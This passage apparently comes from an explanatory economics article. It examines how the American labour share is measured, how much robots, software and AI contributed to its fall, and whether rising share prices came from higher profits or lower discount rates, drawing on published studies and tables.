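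Pay in company shares causes a similar problem. American statisticians count the most common kind of stock option as pay when an employee exercises it. But if an engineer receives shares worth 50,000 dollars and they rise to 150,000 over five years, the increase is a capital gain and never enters the labour share. *Human Capitalists* (Eisfeldt, Falato and Xiaolan, 2023) treats such employees as part-owners of their firms and finds that counting their share-based pay removes a substantial part of the measured decline since the 1980s. These employees also gained directly from rising share prices.

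### What is left of the fall

| Measure of the American labour share | Period | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Official series | 1948–87 to 2010–12 | 6.4 points |
| Self-employed income split like other income | 1948–87 to 2010–12 | 4.7 points |
| Employees only | 1948–87 to 2010–12 | 3.9 points |
| Capital of the self-employed earns the usual return | 1948–87 to 2010–12 | 3.6 points |
| Corporations, after depreciation (CEPR) | 1947 to 2023 | None |
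| Software and research as expenses (Koh and colleagues) | About ninety years | None |
| Corporations, owners' profits treated as pay (Smith and colleagues) | 1978 to 2017 | About a third smaller |

The corrections overlap, and adding them all together would turn the decline into a rise. Those for the self-employed, pass-through owners and share-based pay fix misclassified income, and together they plausibly remove half or more of the official fall up to the mid-2010s. The other two depend partly on which income one thinks should count. For example, someone who thinks reinvested profit benefits shareholders will accept only part of the correction for software and research.

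The American labour share has fallen since 2000 even after most corrections. Cette, Koehl and Philippon corrected for self-employment, housing income and the choice of starting year across a group of rich countries. They found no general decline but called the American share after 2000 "a puzzle", according to their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The labor share is not in general falling* (2019). Their data end before the recent drop of about three percentage points in employees' share, which neither depreciation nor self-employment explains. Share-based pay may explain a little of it, since a boom in technology shares raises the value of the shares these employees hold.

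### Other countries

Karabarbounis and Neiman reported in 2014 that the labour share had fallen in most countries since the early 1980s. Karabarbounis now puts the worldwide fall since 1980 at about 6 percentage points, with declines in most of Europe and Asia and in emerging markets. According to a post on Conversable Economist, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development found that the share fell in 26 of 30 developed economies between 1990 and 2009, and the median fell from 66.1% to 61.7%. The post also cites an American government estimate that, in 22 developed countries other than the United States, the share fell from 72% in 1980 to 60% in 2005.

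The second estimate implies a decline about twice as fast as the first, and the starting date is a likely reason. European wages grew faster than productivity in the 1970s, so labour shares around 1980 were unusually high. A study that starts then counts the return to normal as part of the decline.

Housing also makes the labour share hard to measure. Economists often study the corporate sector because it seems to leave out homes and the self-employed. But in *Revisiting the Global Decline of the (Non-housing) Labor Share*, Gutiérrez and Piton (2020) point out that in many countries outside the United States it includes companies that own and let homes. Rising rents then lower the corporate labour share even if employers change nothing. When they excluded housing, the share was roughly stable in the large European economies but still fell in the United States.

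Karabarbounis accepts that income from owner-occupied homes is hard to measure, but sees no reason to leave it out just because workers own houses too. In his view, the labour share was never meant to describe two separate groups of people. Including this income is reasonable if the question is how income divides between work and property. But the automation and market-power explanations concern what happens inside firms, so figures without housing test them better. In those figures, the United States looks unusual among the large rich economies, and technology that European firms could also buy cannot easily explain this difference on its own.

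The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, estimates in its May 2025 *World Employment and Social Outlook* update that the global labour share fell slightly, from 53.0% of output in 2014 to 52.4% in 2024. These figures include an estimate for the self-employed. The American share has fallen much more since 2019.

### From the labour share to typical pay

Two more terms turn the identity for average pay into one for the worker in the middle:

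median pay = output per hour × labour share × (output prices ÷ consumer prices) × (median pay ÷ average pay)

A fall in any of the last three terms holds down typical pay, but only a fall in the labour share means income moved from workers to owners.

The Economic Policy Institute calculated that American productivity, net of depreciation, grew by about 72% between 1973 and 2014, while a typical worker's hourly pay and benefits grew by about 9%. It attributed more than two thirds of the gap to pay inequality and the falling labour share, and the rest to prices. For the years after 2000, it attributed more than 80% of the gap to pay inequality and the falling labour share.

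Using data to 2016, Stansbury and Summers's *Productivity and Pay* separated the effect of rising pay inequality from that of the falling labour share. If the ratio of average to median pay had stayed at its 1973 level, the median worker would have earned about a third more in 2016. If the labour share had stayed at its 1973 level, the median worker would have earned only 4 to 8% more. Until the mid-2010s, most of the pay that the typical worker missed through these two changes went to better-paid employees. Slower productivity growth had a larger effect than either, as they estimated that median pay would have been about 41% higher if productivity had kept growing as fast as it did from 1949 to 1973.

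Elsby and colleagues point out that the pay of chief executives and other very high earners held the labour share up, so its fall understates the loss for other workers. Between 1980 and 2016 the top 1% of earners doubled their share of wages to 15%. If the labour share went from 64% to 57% over the same years, the other 99%'s part of the economy's income fell from about 59% to 48%, a loss of 11 percentage points, compared with 7 for workers as a whole.

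Stansbury and Summers tested whether pay still rises with productivity by comparing the growth rates of the two over short periods between 1973 and 2016, allowing for unemployment. A chart of pay and productivity drifting apart cannot show whether the link is broken, because some other force may be holding pay down every year. For each extra point of productivity growth, median pay grew by an extra 0.7 to 1 point, and average pay responded about as strongly. The pay of production and non-supervisory workers responded less, growing by an extra 0.4 to 0.7 points.

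The estimates do not rule out a partly broken link between productivity and pay for lower-paid workers. They also rest on few separate episodes, because American productivity growth sped up or slowed down only a handful of times in those years. In the late 1990s, for instance, pay and productivity both grew quickly, but unemployment was also very low. With so little data, it is difficult to separate the effects of productivity and unemployment on pay.

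The gap has changed since their data end. The September edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) contains enough detail to split the gap in average pay for the whole business sector since 2017:

| Growth since 2017 | 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 18.1% | 20.2% |
| Hourly pay, adjusted by the prices firms charge | 14.0% | 12.5% |
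| Hourly pay, adjusted by consumer prices | 10.1% | 9.5% |

The difference between the first two rows reflects the falling labour share, and that between the last two reflects the price indexes. Each explained about half of the gap in 2025, but the labour share explained about 70% by the second quarter of 2026.

These numbers are evidence against the view that pay kept up with productivity. By Feldstein's method, shown in the middle row, pay has fallen well behind productivity since 2017, although it kept close in his data up to 2006. Strain's further adjustment for depreciation would close only a little of the gap, because depreciation has grown by less than a percentage point of income since 2019.

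Some of the latest fall in the labour share may be temporary. Most employers adjust pay about once a year but can change prices at any time, so a burst of inflation lowers the labour share until pay catches up. In the second quarter of 2026, the prices that businesses charged rose at a yearly rate of 7.4%, while hourly pay rose at 2.4%. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, describes the inflation of that spring and summer as oil-driven. Pay had not caught up by the third quarter, when productivity outside farming was 2.4% higher than a year earlier and hourly pay after inflation was 0.7% higher.

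## How much of the fall automation caused

Economists have better data on industrial robots than on any other kind of automation, because the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, counts them by country and industry. It counts only machines that work without an operator and that firms can reprogram for different manual jobs, such as welding, painting or packaging. This excludes looms, lifts and software.

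### Robots and American towns

Comparing places that have many robots with places that have few would be misleading, because firms may buy robots when sales are booming or when relations with their workers are bad, and both affect pay directly. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) therefore estimates how many robots each place was likely to get. It divides the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work. For 19 industries, it measures how fast robots per thousand workers grew between 1993 and 2007 in five European countries that were ahead of the United States in robotics. A zone's exposure is the average of those industry figures, weighted by the share of its workers that each industry employed in 1970. A zone with many car workers in 1970 therefore has high exposure, regardless of how many robots its own firms later bought.

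For each extra robot per thousand workers, hourly pay grew by about 0.9% less between 1990 and 2007. Detroit's exposure was about nine robots per thousand workers higher than that of West Palm Beach in Florida, which implies that its pay fell behind by about 8%. The commuting zones most exposed to robots had not been doing worse than others between 1970 and 1990, before robots spread. The result holds when Acemoglu and Restrepo leave out the ten most exposed zones, and they found no such effect from computers or other kinds of capital.

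The gap between Detroit and West Palm Beach differs from the national effect because people in Florida buy cars that robots made cheaper, and some own shares in the carmakers. Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model of trade between zones to account for this. They estimate that one more robot per thousand workers, roughly the actual increase between 1993 and 2007, lowered average pay across the country by 0.42% and reduced employment by 3.3 jobs per robot. Unlike the local comparison, these estimates depend on the model's assumptions.

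They also compared 19 industries between 1992 and 2007. For each additional robot per thousand workers, an industry's labour share fell by a further 0.8 percentage points, while its output grew faster. They present this as a description, not as proof that robots caused the fall, and with so few industries the plausible range is roughly 0.2 to 1.4 points. Taken at face value, the estimate implies that robots lowered the national labour share by about 0.8 points, roughly a sixth of the fall in the official share between the late twentieth century and 2010–12.

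The European evidence is a further reason to doubt that robots explain most of the fall in the American labour share. Western Europe added 1.6 robots per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, compared with one in the United States. Yet in the eleven other countries that Autor and Kausik studied, ten of them European, the labour share rose slightly on average between 1995 and 2021.

### Software, machinery and routine work

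Most automation since 1980 took other forms, such as specialised machinery and office software. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*, tried to measure all of it. They sorted American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and whether they were born abroad. They then estimated the share of each group's work that machines had taken over, based on which industries employed the group, how far automation had lowered the labour share in those industries, and how much routine work the group did there.

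If automation cut an industry's labour share by 10%, and a group earned half its wages in that industry and was twice as likely as its colleagues to do routine work, the group's task displacement would be 10% (0.5 × 2 × 10%). Between 50% and 70% of the change in the American wage structure over four decades came from falling relative wages among groups that did routine work in fast-automating industries. This relationship held when Acemoglu and Restrepo allowed for rising market power and the decline of unions. Their measures of robots, machinery and software accounted for about half of the differences between industries in how much the labour share changed.

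The first result concerns wage gaps between groups of workers, so it could hold even if owners had gained nothing. For example, a machine that replaces clerks and makes managers more valuable widens wage gaps but can leave the total wage bill unchanged. The second result is more relevant to owners, but it concerns why the labour share fell further in some industries than in others. If the share fell by 8 points in car making and by 2 points in hotels, automation may explain the 6-point difference but none of the 2 points that both lost.

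Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the productivity gain from all this automation was small. If they are right, much of what owners gained from it was income that workers used to receive. In the popular story, by contrast, automation created large gains that owners then kept.

### Germany

The same method gives a different answer in Germany, which has far more robots than the United States. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied it to 402 German local labour markets between 1994 and 2014, when the average area gained 4.6 robots per thousand workers. Each robot removed about 1.7 manufacturing jobs, but the same areas added about 2 service jobs per robot, mostly in firms that work for other businesses. Total employment did not change measurably. Pay fell a little in manufacturing and rose a little in services, and the effect on average pay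 was close to zero.

Dauth and colleagues also used German social security records, which track workers from job to job, to add up what about 720,000 manufacturing workers aged 22 to 44 in 1994 earned over the next twenty years. Workers in an industry at the 75th percentile of robot adoption earned about 3,400 euros less in total than those at the 25th percentile, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. But workers who stayed with their employer, often in a new occupation, earned more, while those who had to move to another firm earned much less and seldom recovered.

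Robots rarely pushed German factory workers out of their jobs. Firms hired fewer young people instead, and the young people they didn't hire went into services or to university. Job losses were concentrated in areas with weaker unions, so a robot's effect on workers depended partly on their bargaining power.

Workers can have steady pay without receiving their full share of the gain. In *German Robots*, an earlier version of the study, Dauth and colleagues found that robots raised productivity but not wages, and so contributed to the fall in labour's share of income. Their 2018 slides, *Adjusting to Robots*, also list a lower labour share among the results. Germany may fit the claim that owners kept the gains better than the claim that robots impoverished workers. The estimates for pay are not entirely settled, because workers who kept their jobs accepted lower wages in the earlier version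 but gained on balance in the 2021 version.

### French firms

*Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) examines what happens inside firms that buy robots, which local comparisons cannot show. It covers 55,390 French manufacturers between 2010 and 2015. Only 598 of them bought robots, but those firms employed a fifth of the manufacturing workforce. Compared with similar firms in the same industry, the buyers' output, measured as value added, grew by 20% more, their hours of work grew by 11% more, and their labour share fell by 4.3 percentage points.

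In their data, output per hour rose by about 9.5% more at the firms that bought robots, and hourly pay by 0.9% more, so about a tenth of the productivity gain reached pay. Earlier research found that about a third reached pay when firms became more productive for other reasons, such as winning a patent. The estimates that give large employers more weight show no gain in pay.

Job gains at these firms led to losses at their rivals. When robot adoption among a firm's competitors rose by 10 percentage points, the firm's employment fell by 2.5%. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that robot adoption over those five years was associated with a net 3.2% fall in industry employment. Their estimate excludes jobs that cheaper goods may have created in other industries.

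The labour share of French manufacturing fell by 0.9 points, although it rose at the typical firm. In the research on superstar firms, the labour share at the typical American firm also did not fall much. About 80% of the shift that offset the rise at the typical French firm came from firms that bought robots. These firms were already large, and they grew larger while their labour shares fell. They had not started with low labour shares or high markups, so in this case the superstar pattern was largely a result of automation. *Robots and the Rise of European Superstar Firms* (Suedekum and Woessner, 2019) similarly found that robots in European manufacturing helped the largest firms grow and shifted income from wages to profits.

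Other research on France found better results for workers. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2023) studied French factories from 1995 to 2017 in *Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics*. To isolate the effect of investment, they used changes in the productivity of foreign machine suppliers, which made new equipment cheaper for the French firms that already bought from them. Investment raised employment at the plant, the firm and the industry, even for unskilled workers. Sales and profits rose, consumer prices fell, and wages did not change. In *The Local Labor Market Effects of Modern Manufacturing Capital*, the same economists found that areas with more of this investment gained both jobs and pay.

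The two French results conflict less than they appear to. Aghion and colleagues studied modern manufacturing equipment in general. Much of it doesn't take over anyone's tasks, and the task model predicts that such equipment helps workers. They also found that industry-wide employment rose only in industries that faced foreign competition. French firms that invested took business from foreign ones, so some of the lost jobs were abroad. In a summary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Aghion and colleagues concluded that workers, consumers and owners can share the gains broadly. Their results suggest that French workers gained through extra jobs and lower prices, but not through higher pay at the firms that invested.

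### Cheaper machines and computers

Robot studies explain small parts of the fall in the labour share. Two macroeconomic estimates attribute about half of the fall to technology, and both depend on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour.

In *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014), Karabarbounis and Neiman concluded that cheaper investment goods, such as machines and computers, caused roughly half of the fall in labour's share of corporate income. After 1975, the price of investment goods relative to consumer goods fell by about 25% worldwide, and the labour share fell by about 5 percentage points. The labour share also fell more in countries where investment goods became cheaper faster. From that pattern they estimated an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 1.25, which they used to calculate how much of the fall cheaper investment goods caused.

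The standard formula shows how much depends on that number:

new capital share = old capital share × (new cost of capital ÷ old cost)^(1 − elasticity)

If capital starts with 35% of income and its cost falls by 25%, an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 1.25 raises capital's share to 37.6%. Labour's share falls by 2.6 points, about half of the actual fall. With an elasticity below one, labour's share would rise instead.

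Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor are below one. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval's *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (2021) uses records of individual plants to estimate a value between 0.5 and 0.7 for American manufacturing. Sebastian Gechert and colleagues (2022) collected 3,186 published estimates, which averaged 0.9. After correcting for publication bias and weaknesses of method, they put the typical value at 0.3. One such weakness was relying on comparisons between countries, as Karabarbounis and Neiman did.

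| Elasticity | Source | Capital share after a 25% fall in cost | Change in labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | Karabarbounis and Neiman | 37.6% | −2.6 points |
| 0.92 | Autor and Kausik, United States | 34.2% | +0.8 points |
| 0.6 | Oberfield and Raval, midpoint | 31.2% | +3.8 points |
| 0.3 | Gechert and colleagues | 28.6% | +6.4 points |

The margin of error around Autor and Kausik's estimate of the elasticity for the eleven other countries includes values above one, and the studies they cite range from 0.5 to 1.5. Still, cheaper capital in general is a weak explanation for a falling labour share unless the elasticity is near the top of that range. Oberfield and Raval conclude that the fall in the labour share in American manufacturing must have come from changes in how firms produce. Their method attributes to technology whatever factor prices don't explain, so it would also count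 a loss of workers' bargaining power as a change in technology.

Maya Eden and Paul Gaggl, in *On the Welfare Implications of Automation*, avoid the problem by separating computers, software and communications equipment from other capital. They find that the rise in this equipment's share of income matches about half of the fall in the American labour share since the 1950s. The share going to workers in routine jobs fell by much more than that, while the share going to workers in other jobs rose.

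Their account needs a high elasticity of substitution only between computers and the routine workers they replace, while buildings and ordinary machines can still complement labour. There is good reason to believe this, because computer prices collapsed while the income going to computers grew, as one would expect if computers replaced other inputs easily. For example, if computers receive 1% of income and their cost falls by 90%, their share drops to 0.3% when the elasticity between computers and everything else is 0.5, but rises to 3.2% when it is 1.5.

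Eden and Gaggl estimate that this automation raised overall welfare modestly. Their figures are for gross income, which includes the money spent replacing old equipment. Firms have to replace computers quickly, so much of the income that moved from clerks to computers went on replacements and could not raise share prices.

### Why the explanations add up to too much

Gene Grossman and Ezra Oberfield, reviewing this research in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share* (2022), point out that the published explanations together account for far more than the whole fall. The studies already described add up to more than three times the decline. Karabarbounis and Neiman attribute half of it to cheaper investment goods, and Eden and Gaggl attribute half to computers. Stansbury and Summers can explain all of it by lost labour rents, Koh and colleagues all of it by how software and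 research are accounted for, and Smith and colleagues a third of it by pass-through firms. The studies cover different countries and periods and use different measures, so the sum is not a proper total, but those differences cannot account for such a large excess.

One reason is that researchers measure the same event in different ways. A large French manufacturer that bought robots, took customers from its rivals and cut its labour share would count as automation in one study, as rising concentration in another and as a rising markup in a third. Bargaining power also overlaps with automation. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2024), Acemoglu and Restrepo found that American firms tended to automate jobs that paid more than workers could earn elsewhere. Stansbury and Summers count the lost pay as a loss of labour rents.

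Causes can also depend on each other. Suppose a strong union would have kept robots out of a factory, but the union weakens, the firm installs robots and the factory's labour share falls by 10 points. The fall required both the weaker union and the robots, so a study of either cause would rightly attribute all 10 points to it.

Grossman and Oberfield also worry that much of the evidence comes from comparing firms, industries or regions, and that turning these comparisons into a national total requires a model of how those firms, industries or regions affect each other. In France, for example, anyone who looked only at the firms that bought robots would conclude that robots create jobs.

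There is therefore no single answer to what percentage of the fall automation caused. The claim that robots alone caused most of the American decline is hard to defend. Machines and software, broadly defined, plausibly played some part in about half of it, but the other half cannot then be assigned to market power and weak unions as if they were separate from automation.

### Britain's pause

The British industrial revolution is the best-documented case of workers waiting a long time for the gains from new machines. In *Engels' Pause*, Robert Allen (2009) estimated that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%. The profit rate doubled, and profits took a larger share of national income at the expense of both workers and landowners. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

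On these figures, wages relative to output per worker fell by 23% in the first period and then recovered most of the loss, ending the century about 10% below where they started. Landowners did not take the gains, contrary to what Ricardo would have expected, partly because Britain began to import much more of its food.

In Allen's model, the pause ended because capital accumulated. New technology raised the demand for capital, which raised profits. Owners saved much of those profits and invested them in more machines, and in time there was enough capital per worker to push wages up. This process requires owners to spend their profits on new capital, because buying existing shares or land from each other would not have the same effect.

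Gregory Clark, another economic historian, uses different prices for what workers bought and finds that real wages rose earlier, which would make the pause shorter. Even on Allen's figures, Britain is a single case, with a labour force that grew quickly and few legal unions for most of the period. Its history shows that a gap between productivity and pay can close after several decades, and the American labour share has been falling for only about twenty-five years. But the gap may not close this time. In the model of Moll and colleagues, the return to capital stays permanently higher and wages never fully catch up.

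### Artificial intelligence

AI came too late to cause most of the fall in the American labour share. ChatGPT, the chatbot that made AI widely used, appeared in November 2022. About half of the fall in the official labour share since 2000 had happened by 2010–12, and only the latest 4 points or so are recent enough for AI to have contributed. Some of that recent fall happened because prices rose faster than pay.

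AI can lower the labour share without replacing any workers. Companies that design chips or rent out computing power earn large profits with few employees, so when their sales grow quickly, a larger part of national income goes to owners. Economists would see this in these companies' profits before they saw any effect on the pay of people who use AI.

Antonio Minniti, Klaus Prettner and Francesco Venturini used patents to measure how much AI each European region develops. In *AI Innovation and the Labor Share in European Regions* (2025), they found that a doubling of AI innovation went with a fall of 0.5% to 1.6% in a region's labour share, or 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points at the average share of 52%. High- and medium-skilled workers lost most, mainly through lower wages. The data start in 2000, so most of the patents concern older kinds of AI. Patents also show where firms invent AI, which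 may not be where employers use it.

Studies of people who use AI at work have found little effect on pay so far. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official pay records. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, they could rule out an average effect on earnings or hours larger than 1%. Users saved about 3% of their working time, and only 3% to 7% of that gain reached their pay. The data end in 2024, before firms had AI systems that could finish long tasks on their own, so they are weak evidence about the effect of current systems.

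Younger workers may already be losing out. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records for *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to others. Employers mainly changed how many people they employed, and pay changed little. Dauth and colleagues found a similar pattern with robots in Germany, where existing workers kept their jobs and firms hired fewer newcomers. If AI follows that pattern, average pay could hold steady for years while the wage bill falls behind output, and workers' losses would appear in the labour share before they appeared in wage statistics.

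## Whether share prices rose because of profits or lower discount rates

If automation raised share prices by moving income to owners, the increase must have come from higher profits rather than from investors accepting lower returns. Share values did not track economic growth. From 1966 to 1989, the output of American companies grew by 3.8% a year after inflation, but the value of their shares grew by only 1.8%. From 1989 to 2017, output growth slowed to 2.6% a year, while share values grew by 7.2%. Growth in after-tax profits sped up along with share values, from 1.4% a year in the first period to 5.1% in the second.

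In a 2025 study in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Greenwald and colleagues tracked who received the output of American companies after depreciation.

| Share of corporate output | 1966 | 1989 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' pay | 67.0% | 72.7% | 67.7% |
| Profit after tax | 15.3% | 8.9% | 17.4% |

The profit share includes earnings from foreign subsidiaries, which helps explain why it rose more than labour's share fell after 1989. When Greenwald and colleagues let one component change at a time, labour's falling share explained most of the rise in the profit share. Foreign earnings explained a smaller part, and taxes and interest together explained almost none.

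### Four causes of the boom

To estimate how much of the rise in share prices came from this shift, Greenwald and colleagues built a model in which one group owns all the shares and lives on what companies pay out, while everyone else lives on wages. Companies reinvest a fixed fraction of output and pay the rest of their profit to shareholders. Four things can change the value of shares: output, the profit share, the after-inflation interest rate on safe short-term debt, and the price of risk (the reward shareholders demand for each unit of risk).

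Each of the four has a part that changes slowly and a part that fades quickly. A share is a claim on decades of profits, so investors pay little attention to a change they expect to disappear in a year or two. A slow change in the profit share is estimated to take about 18 years to fade by half, and a slow change in interest rates about five.

Greenwald and colleagues fitted the model to quarterly data from 1952 to 2017. The data included professional forecasters' ten-year predictions of growth and interest rates, and an estimate of the risk premium from the prices of share options. They calculated how much share values would have risen if one of the model's four factors had changed as it did and the others had stayed at their 1989 levels.

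| Cause | Part of the rise, 1989–2017 | Rise in share values from this cause alone |
|---|---|---|
| Income shifting to shareholders | 40% | 95% |
| Economic growth | 25% | 51% |
| Lower price of risk | 21% | 41% |
| Lower interest rates | 14% | 27% |
| All four | 100% | 430% |

The separate rises multiply to bring share values per person to 5.3 times their starting level, which is growth of about 6% a year. The 7.2% rate is for total share value, which grew faster because the population also grew.

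The 90% range is 19% to 66% for the income shift, slightly below zero to 43% for the price of risk, and 10% to 19% for interest rates. The income shift was therefore very probably a larger cause than lower interest rates, but its exact size is uncertain.

From 1952 to 1988, share values per person rose by only 150%, and economic growth accounted for 108% of that rise. A lower price of risk added another 26%, while income shifting away from shareholders subtracted 18% and higher interest rates subtracted 16%. On these estimates, share values rose in the later period mostly for reasons other than economic growth.

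Much of the later gain was unexpected. In the model, shares returned about 7.1% a year more than short-term government debt from 1952 to 2017, but investors had reason to expect only 5.4% more. The other 1.7 points a year came from good luck for shareholders, mostly a shift of income toward them.

### What the 40% depends on

In this model, higher profits raise share prices because companies pay out more cash and because that cash becomes safer. Suppose companies must reinvest 6% of output. If the profit share is 8%, shareholders receive 2% of output, and a one-percentage-point fall in the profit share halves their income. If the profit share is 16%, they receive 10% of output, and the same fall cuts their income by a tenth. Investors therefore demand a smaller reward for risk when the profit share is high.

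About 57% of the income shift's effect, or 23 of the 40 percentage points, came from extra cash, and the other roughly 17 points came from this greater safety. The cash part is easier to defend. The evidence for the safety part is that valuation ratios have tended to be high when the profit share was high. If investors expected high profits to fade and did not think shares had become safer, valuation ratios should have been low at those times. When Greenwald and colleagues estimated the strength of the safety effect from the data, they got almost the same result, but with a wide margin of error.

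The estimate also depends on how long investors expected high profits to last. With reinvestment at 6% of output, the cash left for shareholders roughly quadrupled, from about 3% of output in 1989 to about 11% in 2017. But the model implies that the income shift only about doubled share values, because investors expected part of it to reverse. In a simpler calculation that counts only the extra cash, the income shift explains 30% of the rise in share values relative to output if half of any change in the profit share fades within nine years, 47% if that takes 17 years, and 103% if the change is permanent. The data cover too short a period to rule out a permanent change.

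Starting in 1989 makes shareholders' gains look larger because the profit share was unusually low that year. By 2017 labour's share had only returned to about its 1966 level, so part of what shareholders gained was income that had shifted to workers in the two decades before 1989. Greenwald and colleagues tried other starting dates and found that the income shift was still a large cause of the rise in share prices, except when they started around the dot-com boom or after 2010.

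In the 2019 version of the study, Greenwald and colleagues attributed 54% of the rise in the value of nonfinancial companies to the income shift. The published version covers all companies and puts the figure at 40%. It also includes a different 54% figure, which is the income shift's share of the rise in share values relative to output.

The model takes the rise in the profit share as given, so it doesn't explain why the share rose. Greenwald and colleagues point out that when markets are competitive and workers earn what they add, a shift in the profit share is mathematically the same as a change in labour's importance in production. Automation lowers labour's share this way in the task model. But the study would have attributed the same 40% to profits if the same profits had come from rising markups or weaker unions.

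Some of the shift may also have gone to employees paid in shares, whose gains are only partly included in official figures. The data end in 2017, before the latest fall in the labour share and the boom in AI shares.

### A century of corporate cash flow

Atkeson, Heathcote and Perri (2025) give profits an even larger role in *Reconciling Macroeconomics and Finance for the U.S. Corporate Sector*. They study American corporations from 1929 to 2023, using accounts that record output, payments and market value on the same basis. They measure the value of whole companies as shares plus debt, minus financial assets such as cash. The matching cash flow is what remains after companies pay for workers, taxes and new investment.

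In an earlier draft, Atkeson and colleagues report that this cash flow fell from about 14% of after-tax corporate output in 1929 to 6% around the Second World War. It then rose from 6% in the late 1990s to roughly 14% in 2023. The value of companies relative to output also fell and rose again. If investors had always paid 31.25 times cash flow, company values would have followed much the same long-run path as they actually did.

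In the short run, prices often depart from that multiple. A high price relative to today's cash flow means either that investors expect cash flow to grow or that they accept a lower return. Atkeson and colleagues found that in the fifteen years after prices were high relative to cash flow, cash flow usually grew and returns were only somewhat lower than normal. They concluded that almost all the movement in company values relative to output came from changes in the share of output that investors expected owners to receive in the long run. At their multiple, a permanent rise of one percentage point in that share adds about 31% of a year's output to the value of companies.

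This also suggests that lower interest rates explain little of the rise in share prices. According to NBER's *What Drives Stock Price Fluctuations?* (2025), a summary of the research, a modest fall in expected growth since the 1990s is enough to explain the fall in safe interest rates, and if rates fall only as much as expected growth does, share prices don't change.

Atkeson and colleagues divide cash flow into a return on measured capital and a residual called factorless income. Barkai disagrees with Karabarbounis and Neiman about what this residual means. It has risen from about 2% of corporate output in 2000 to about 10%, largely because labour's share fell. Horwich (2025) reports in *Volatile stocks, stable capital spending, and the role of "factorless" income*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, that it reached 1.34 trillion dollars in 2024. If it stays constant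 as a share of output, the future income is worth 35.4 trillion dollars, or 44% of the 81 trillion dollars that investors thought American companies were worth that year.

This calculation does not show whether the residual came from automation. Atkeson and colleagues assume that the relationship between labour, capital and output has not changed in a century, so their method, like the markup estimates, can count the effects of automation as pure profit. If automation cut labour's share of after-tax income from 71% to 65%, the method would produce a residual of 8.5% even if there were no pure profit.

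Their result also conflicts with much earlier research, in which economists who used dividends per share, the usual measure, mostly found that changes in required returns drove share prices. Dividends are a poor measure of what owners receive, since many companies now return cash by buying back their own shares. But Atkeson and colleagues say that economists still need to explain why different data on the same companies lead to such different conclusions.

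### Why prices did not rise more

Lower interest rates should have raised share prices much more than they did. *Accounting for Macro-Finance Trends* (Farhi and Gourio, 2018) compares the United States in 1984–2000 with 2001–16. The average yield on ten-year government bonds, after expected inflation, fell from 3.9% to 1.1%. The ratio of share prices to dividends rose only from 42 to 50, and the ratio of share prices to operating earnings did not rise.

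At 42 times dividends, shares have a dividend yield of about 2.4%. In the standard formula, that yield equals the discount rate minus the growth rate of dividends. If the discount rate had fallen by the full 2.9 points that bond yields did and nothing else had changed, the difference would have been negative and the formula would have given no finite price. The dividend yield fell by only about 0.4 points, so something offset about 2.5 points of the fall in bond yields. Growth in output per worker slowed by 0.6 points, which leaves almost 2 points to explain.

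Farhi and Gourio conclude that investors began to demand a higher premium for risk. They attribute the widening gap between the return on companies' capital and the interest rate mainly to greater risk and greater market power, and find little role for technical change. Gauti Eggertsson, Jacob Robbins and Ella Wold studied many of the same trends and attributed them mainly to market power and a greater supply of savings. Farhi and Gourio argue that models that leave out risk attribute too much to market power. They also find that allowing for capital that statisticians don't measure reduces the role of market power but leaves the role of risk about the same.

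Greenwald and colleagues find that the risk premium fell, while Farhi and Gourio find that it rose. They differ because they make different assumptions about how permanent the fall in interest rates was. Farhi and Gourio compare two eras and treat the change between them as permanent. Lower rates alone would then have raised share prices by more than they actually rose, so a higher risk premium has to offset the difference. Greenwald and colleagues assume that investors expected rates to recover, as forecasters did. When they changed their model to make the fall permanent, lower rates explained 74% of the rise in share values between 1989 and 2017, and the risk premium rose, as Farhi and Gourio found.

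The estimated effect of the income shift hardly changed in that test. Economists can observe profits directly in the data, but they have to use the model to infer how much investors' views on risk changed. They can therefore disagree about interest rates and risk and still agree that rising profits caused a large part of the rise in share prices.

In *Duration-Based Stock Valuation* (2020), Jules van Binsbergen, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, directly challenges the view that profits explain the rise in share prices. Much of the value of shares comes from dividends decades away, so he compared shares with a portfolio of government bonds whose payments lay equally far in the future. Over recent decades, the bonds returned about as much as the shares. Bond payments don't depend on profits, so lower interest rates alone could have produced returns as large as shareholders earned.

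But profits did rise, so if lower rates had affected shares as much as bonds, shares should have done much better than bonds. They did not, which is another form of Farhi and Gourio's puzzle. Events since 2021 also count against the comparison. American shares rose between August 2021 and October 2026, even though the yield on ten-year inflation-protected bonds also rose. An equal rise in the discount rate on a payment due in thirty years would have cut the payment's value by about two thirds.

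### Companies that can automate

Research on the whole market cannot connect share prices to automation, but a few studies of individual companies try to. Miao Ben Zhang's *Labor-Technology Substitution* (2019) compares American companies that employ many people in routine jobs with others in the same industry. The companies with more routine workers cut more of those jobs and bought more machines in downturns, and their shares had lower average returns. Zhang argues that being able to replace workers with machines when business is bad is a kind of insurance, so investors see these companies as safer and pay more for the same expected profits. On this account, the possibility of automation raises share prices by lowering the discount rate, even before companies replace any workers.

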